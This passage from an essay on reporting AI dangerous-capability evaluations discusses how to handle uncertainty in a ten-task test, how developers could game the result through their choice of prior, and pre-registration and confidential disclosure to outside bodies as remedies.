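A probability of 32% looks more exact than ten tasks can justify, because it changes so much with the prior. Rounding it and printing the range beside it both help. Leaving it out would not make the decision depend any less on assumptions, and "below threshold" is more misleading because it treats a one-in-three chance as zero. Stating a figure's uncertainty also seems to reduce trust only slightly. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website, and the reduction occurred mostly when the uncertainty was in words instead of numbers.

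A more serious problem is that a developer can choose a prior for the result it gives. In the example, a developer could avoid safeguards by choosing the narrowest of the six priors. Banning priors would not solve this, since the developer could still choose among estimators, response curves and cut scores. A better remedy is to register the prior with an outside body before the test, along with a few alternatives that the developer did not pick. STREAM gives full credit for stating whether the developer registered its interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends an appropriate separation between the teams that build a model and those that assess it. This separation makes a biased choice less likely, although both teams still work for the same company.

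Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a task that describes how to modify a pathogen. Future models could also train on published tasks, which would ruin the test. But almost everything in the 150-word report is a number that doesn't reveal what the tasks contain. An evaluator can publish results under code names and omit the subject of each task. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The statement is useful only if it covers specific points, such as that the tasks resemble the danger and that the cut score didn't change after the test. In the EU, the AI Office can receive material that the public can't, and the European Commission's code keeps that material confidential.

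A developer might still point to a wide interval and conclude that nobody knows enough to act. A rule agreed in advance prevents this. If the estimate is below the cut score and the posterior is roughly a bell curve, a less precise test even strengthens the case for safeguards.

| Posterior standard deviation | Crossing probability | Safeguards at a line of 0.09? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.03 | No |
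| 0.3 | 0.18 | Yes |
| 0.61 (the ten-task test) | 0.32 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 0.39 | Yes |

The EU code also leans toward caution, since its signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle when the data don't yet allow a complete assessment of a risk. But a developer could use a wide interval as an excuse to keep unnecessary safeguards indefinitely. A developer that has promised to remove them after four or fewer successes on ten new tasks should also set a date for running those tasks.
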